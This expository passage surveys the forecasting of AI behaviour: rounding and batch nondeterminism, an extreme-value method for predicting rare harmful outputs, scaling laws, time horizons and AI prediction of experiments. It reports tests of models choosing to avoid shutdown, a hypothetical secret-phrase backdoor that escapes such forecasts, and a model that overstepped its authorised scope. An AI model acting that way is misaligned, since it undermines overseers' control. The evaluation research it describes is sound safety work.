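The differences start with rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a computer adds $10^{20}$ to 0.1 and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model selects, and every later token depends on that selection.

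A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The answer to your prompt therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. Many people had blamed the chips, which do thousands of calculations in parallel and may finish them in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this wasn't the reason, since a server gives exactly the same results if you send it exactly the same set of requests. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect of batch size with an 8-billion-parameter model, whose average answer length ranged from 674 to 737 tokens depending only on how many requests ran together.

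The forecaster here lacks data about the other requests. As with the doubling map, a difference too small to notice can grow until it changes everything that follows. Unlike chaos in nature, this problem has an engineering solution. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for a workload from 26 seconds to 42.

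LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a version of deterministic inference with an average slowdown of about 34%. This version also lets users fix the seed, the number that determines the random draws, so answers are repeatable even above temperature zero. Someone with the same model, seed, software and hardware can then predict every word of an answer by running a copy.

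### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Developers often care less about a model's exact words than about how often it will do something harmful. They can test thousands of prompts, but users may send billions. A failure rate too low to show up in a few thousand tests, such as one in 100,000, would still mean 10,000 failures in a billion prompts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from each test. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the thousandth try. They therefore estimated, for every prompt, the probability p that the model's answer would show the behaviour, instead of recording a single pass or fail. Their method then goes as follows:

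1. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which increases with p.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores. Plot each score against ln n, where 1/n is the share of test prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points, and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

They expected a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises.

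A straight line means that ln p shrinks towards zero by a fixed factor whenever n grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts typically works once in $10^6$ tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in $10^4$. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. Applying it again gives an exponent of 2.67 for 10,000 prompts, or about one try in 460, and 1.78 for 100,000 prompts, or about one in 60. A tester who saw no harmful answer among 1,000 prompts could therefore predict that some prompt would work fairly often after release.

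Jones and colleagues tested the method on models from Anthropic, where most of them worked. In the main experiment, they studied the probability that a model would write a particular sentence with instructions for making a dangerous chemical or biological substance. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

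Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model seem safer than it is. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

They also forecast the chance that at least one of many prompts would produce the harmful sentence. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce it. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. The forecasts covered up to 500,000 prompts, and with 1,000 test prompts they were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of about 20.

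The method did better on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as whether the model would avoid being shut down. Here the prompts were 100,000 sets of standing instructions like those companies give a model when they build a product on it. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, or 0.14 when none of the test prompts made the misaligned answer more likely than the other. But a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do when free to act.

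Several things cause these errors:

- **Missing data.** Each forecast depends on only ten prompts, so another random sample can give a noticeably different line. The sample may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds.
- **Measurement.** A model can give the same instructions in many different sentences. To catch these, Jones and colleagues sampled up to 500 answers per prompt and looked for a keyword, which is expensive and still approximate.
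- **Changed conditions.** The test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source. After release, people who want harmful answers will look for prompts that work, and other users will find new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues didn't test how well their forecasts hold up when the prompts change in these ways.

Rice's theorem doesn't account for the limits of these forecasts, because it rules out a checker that works for every program, while the forecasts concern one model and a stated source of prompts. But the method assumes that the most dangerous prompts lie on the same curve as slightly less dangerous ones. If someone had trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, forecasters might see no sign of it in the scores of ordinary prompts.

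Developers still learn about much of a model's behaviour by running it. In September 2026, for example, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Scaling laws

Researchers can forecast what a future model will do by training smaller models and extending the trend, since the future model doesn't exist yet and can't be run. The quantity they predict best is the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. The loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08.

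In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss falls smoothly as developers use larger models, more text and more computation. Such regularities are called scaling laws. A common form is

$$L(C)=L_0+aC^{-b},$$

where C is the amount of computation used in training, $L_0$ is a floor that the loss approaches, and a and b are numbers that one finds by fitting the curve to small models. Suppose three training runs, each with ten times as much computation as the one before, give losses of 2.70, 2.60 and 2.51. The curve through these points has a floor of 1.7, and the part above the floor shrinks by 10% at each step. For a run 10,000 times larger than the third, it predicts a loss of 2.23.

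Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on a collection of computer code that wasn't in the training data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a curve to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It didn't use any partial results from GPT-4's own training.

This is a shortcut, but only for a single number. Nobody can predict the individual weights without doing the training. Unlike the proof about Rule 146's black regions, a scaling law is mainly an observed pattern. It could fail if developers change the architecture or the data, or run out of good text.

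### From loss to performance on tasks

People rarely want to know a model's loss. They want to know whether it can fix a bug or plan an attack, and the loss is a poor guide to that. One reason is arithmetic. If a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability, its success rate changes like this:

| Accuracy per token | Success on the task |
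|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A steady improvement in single-token accuracy therefore looks like a sudden jump on the task. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scores of this kind. The success rates of small models alone give a forecaster almost nothing to extrapolate from. A finer measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, can make the trend visible earlier.

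OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict how well GPT-4 would solve programming problems of various difficulties. Most predictions were accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems.

Other trends reversed. In one test, a model reads about a bet and its outcome, and has to judge whether the bet was a good decision given what the person knew beforehand. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, apparently because they judged the decision by its outcome. Extending that trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did much better than the smaller models.

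The loss is also an average over all kinds of text, while a particular task may depend on a small part of that text. After the main training run, developers train the model further on instructions and on problems with checkable answers, and they give it tools and more time to work. These changes can greatly improve its performance on tasks, but the original scaling law doesn't cover them.

### What experts expected for 2026

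METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, developed a measure called the time horizon, which can be used to compare models on longer tasks. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the time a person needs. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which this curve is at 80%. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours succeeds at about four out of five tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The model itself may take much less time, or more.

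In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert on its panel expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. The best result had already reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, with almost eight months to go. In 2025 METR had estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the best result would reach 3.4 hours in about four weeks.

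So unless progress almost stopped in May, the median forecast was too low. This is a single forecast of a single measure, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's median should be too low half the time, so this miss alone doesn't show that experts are biased.

The experts lacked data that nobody outside the companies had, such as what the next models would be like and when they would come out. Progress may also have sped up, which would make a forecast based on the pace of earlier years too low. Undecidability has nothing to do with an error like this, and a faster computer wouldn't have prevented it. The measure is also uncertain because few tasks are long enough for the best models to fail at them, so a handful of results can shift the upper end of the curve considerably. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, where the goal may be unclear and nobody can check the result automatically.

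### Predicting experiments without running them

Some forecasters now use language models to predict the results of research. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments in which someone had changed how an AI model is trained or run. The experiments took about 172,000 hours on high-end chips, or 65 hours each on average, so skipping the unpromising ones would save a lot of money. A language model was given a description of each proposed change and predicted how much it would help.

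They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the results with the actual order. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 on average for random guesses, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between an experiment's predicted and actual places among n experiments, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For example, if a forecaster ranks five experiments correctly except for swapping the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

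The language model's average correlation was 0.51 without records of earlier experiments and 0.77 when it was given the results of other experiments from the same research setting. For normally distributed data, a correlation of 0.51 means picking the better of two experiments about two thirds of the time, and 0.77 means about four fifths. In a separate test, records from other settings raised the average by less, from 0.63 to 0.73.

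Wang and colleagues compared the benefits of more data and more computation. In one setting, letting the model reason for as long as possible raised the correlation from 0.61 to only 0.65, while giving it the records and keeping its reasoning short raised the correlation to 0.89. They also tested 13 language models, and the weakest with the records did better than the strongest without them. Most of the avoidable error in this setting therefore came from missing data.

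Predictions based on past results can be wrong when conditions change. One proposed experiment was to try a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other settings, so a simple average of the most similar past results predicted an improvement. But this setting already used Muon, and the variant made the network worse. The language model predicted how much worse almost exactly, even without records of past results, presumably because it took into account what the setting already included.

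Laboratory experiments are harder to predict. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tested 13 AI systems, including versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 116 tasks from chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. In a typical task, a system had to rank chemical reactions by how much product they would yield. It had up to eight hours and could search the web and run simulations, but was not allowed to look up the results. On the 100 tasks based on published studies, the best system's average correlation was 0.48 and the worst's was 0.23.

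More computation didn't help here either. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra typically took almost five times as long as at a medium one and scored no better. The systems' rankings agreed with each other more than with the measurements (0.52 compared with 0.33). Tu and colleagues found that the systems tended to rely on the same simple assumptions, such as that more of some property is always better. When the systems ran simulations, they often calculated something convenient that had little influence on the outcome. Such a calculation can be accurate and still give a bad forecast, because the forecaster has misunderstood what the outcome depends on.

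These scores don't show how well AI systems would predict an average experiment. Tu and colleagues left out comparisons with an obvious trend, which would have been easy, and those where the differences might be measurement error, which nobody could predict. They also chose many of the published tasks partly for their difficulty, judged mainly by how GPT-6 Astra did in trial runs. They took the other 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, without using any model's scores to choose them. Twelve of the 13 systems ranked the results of those experiments significantly better than chance, which they can't have done by remembering the answers.
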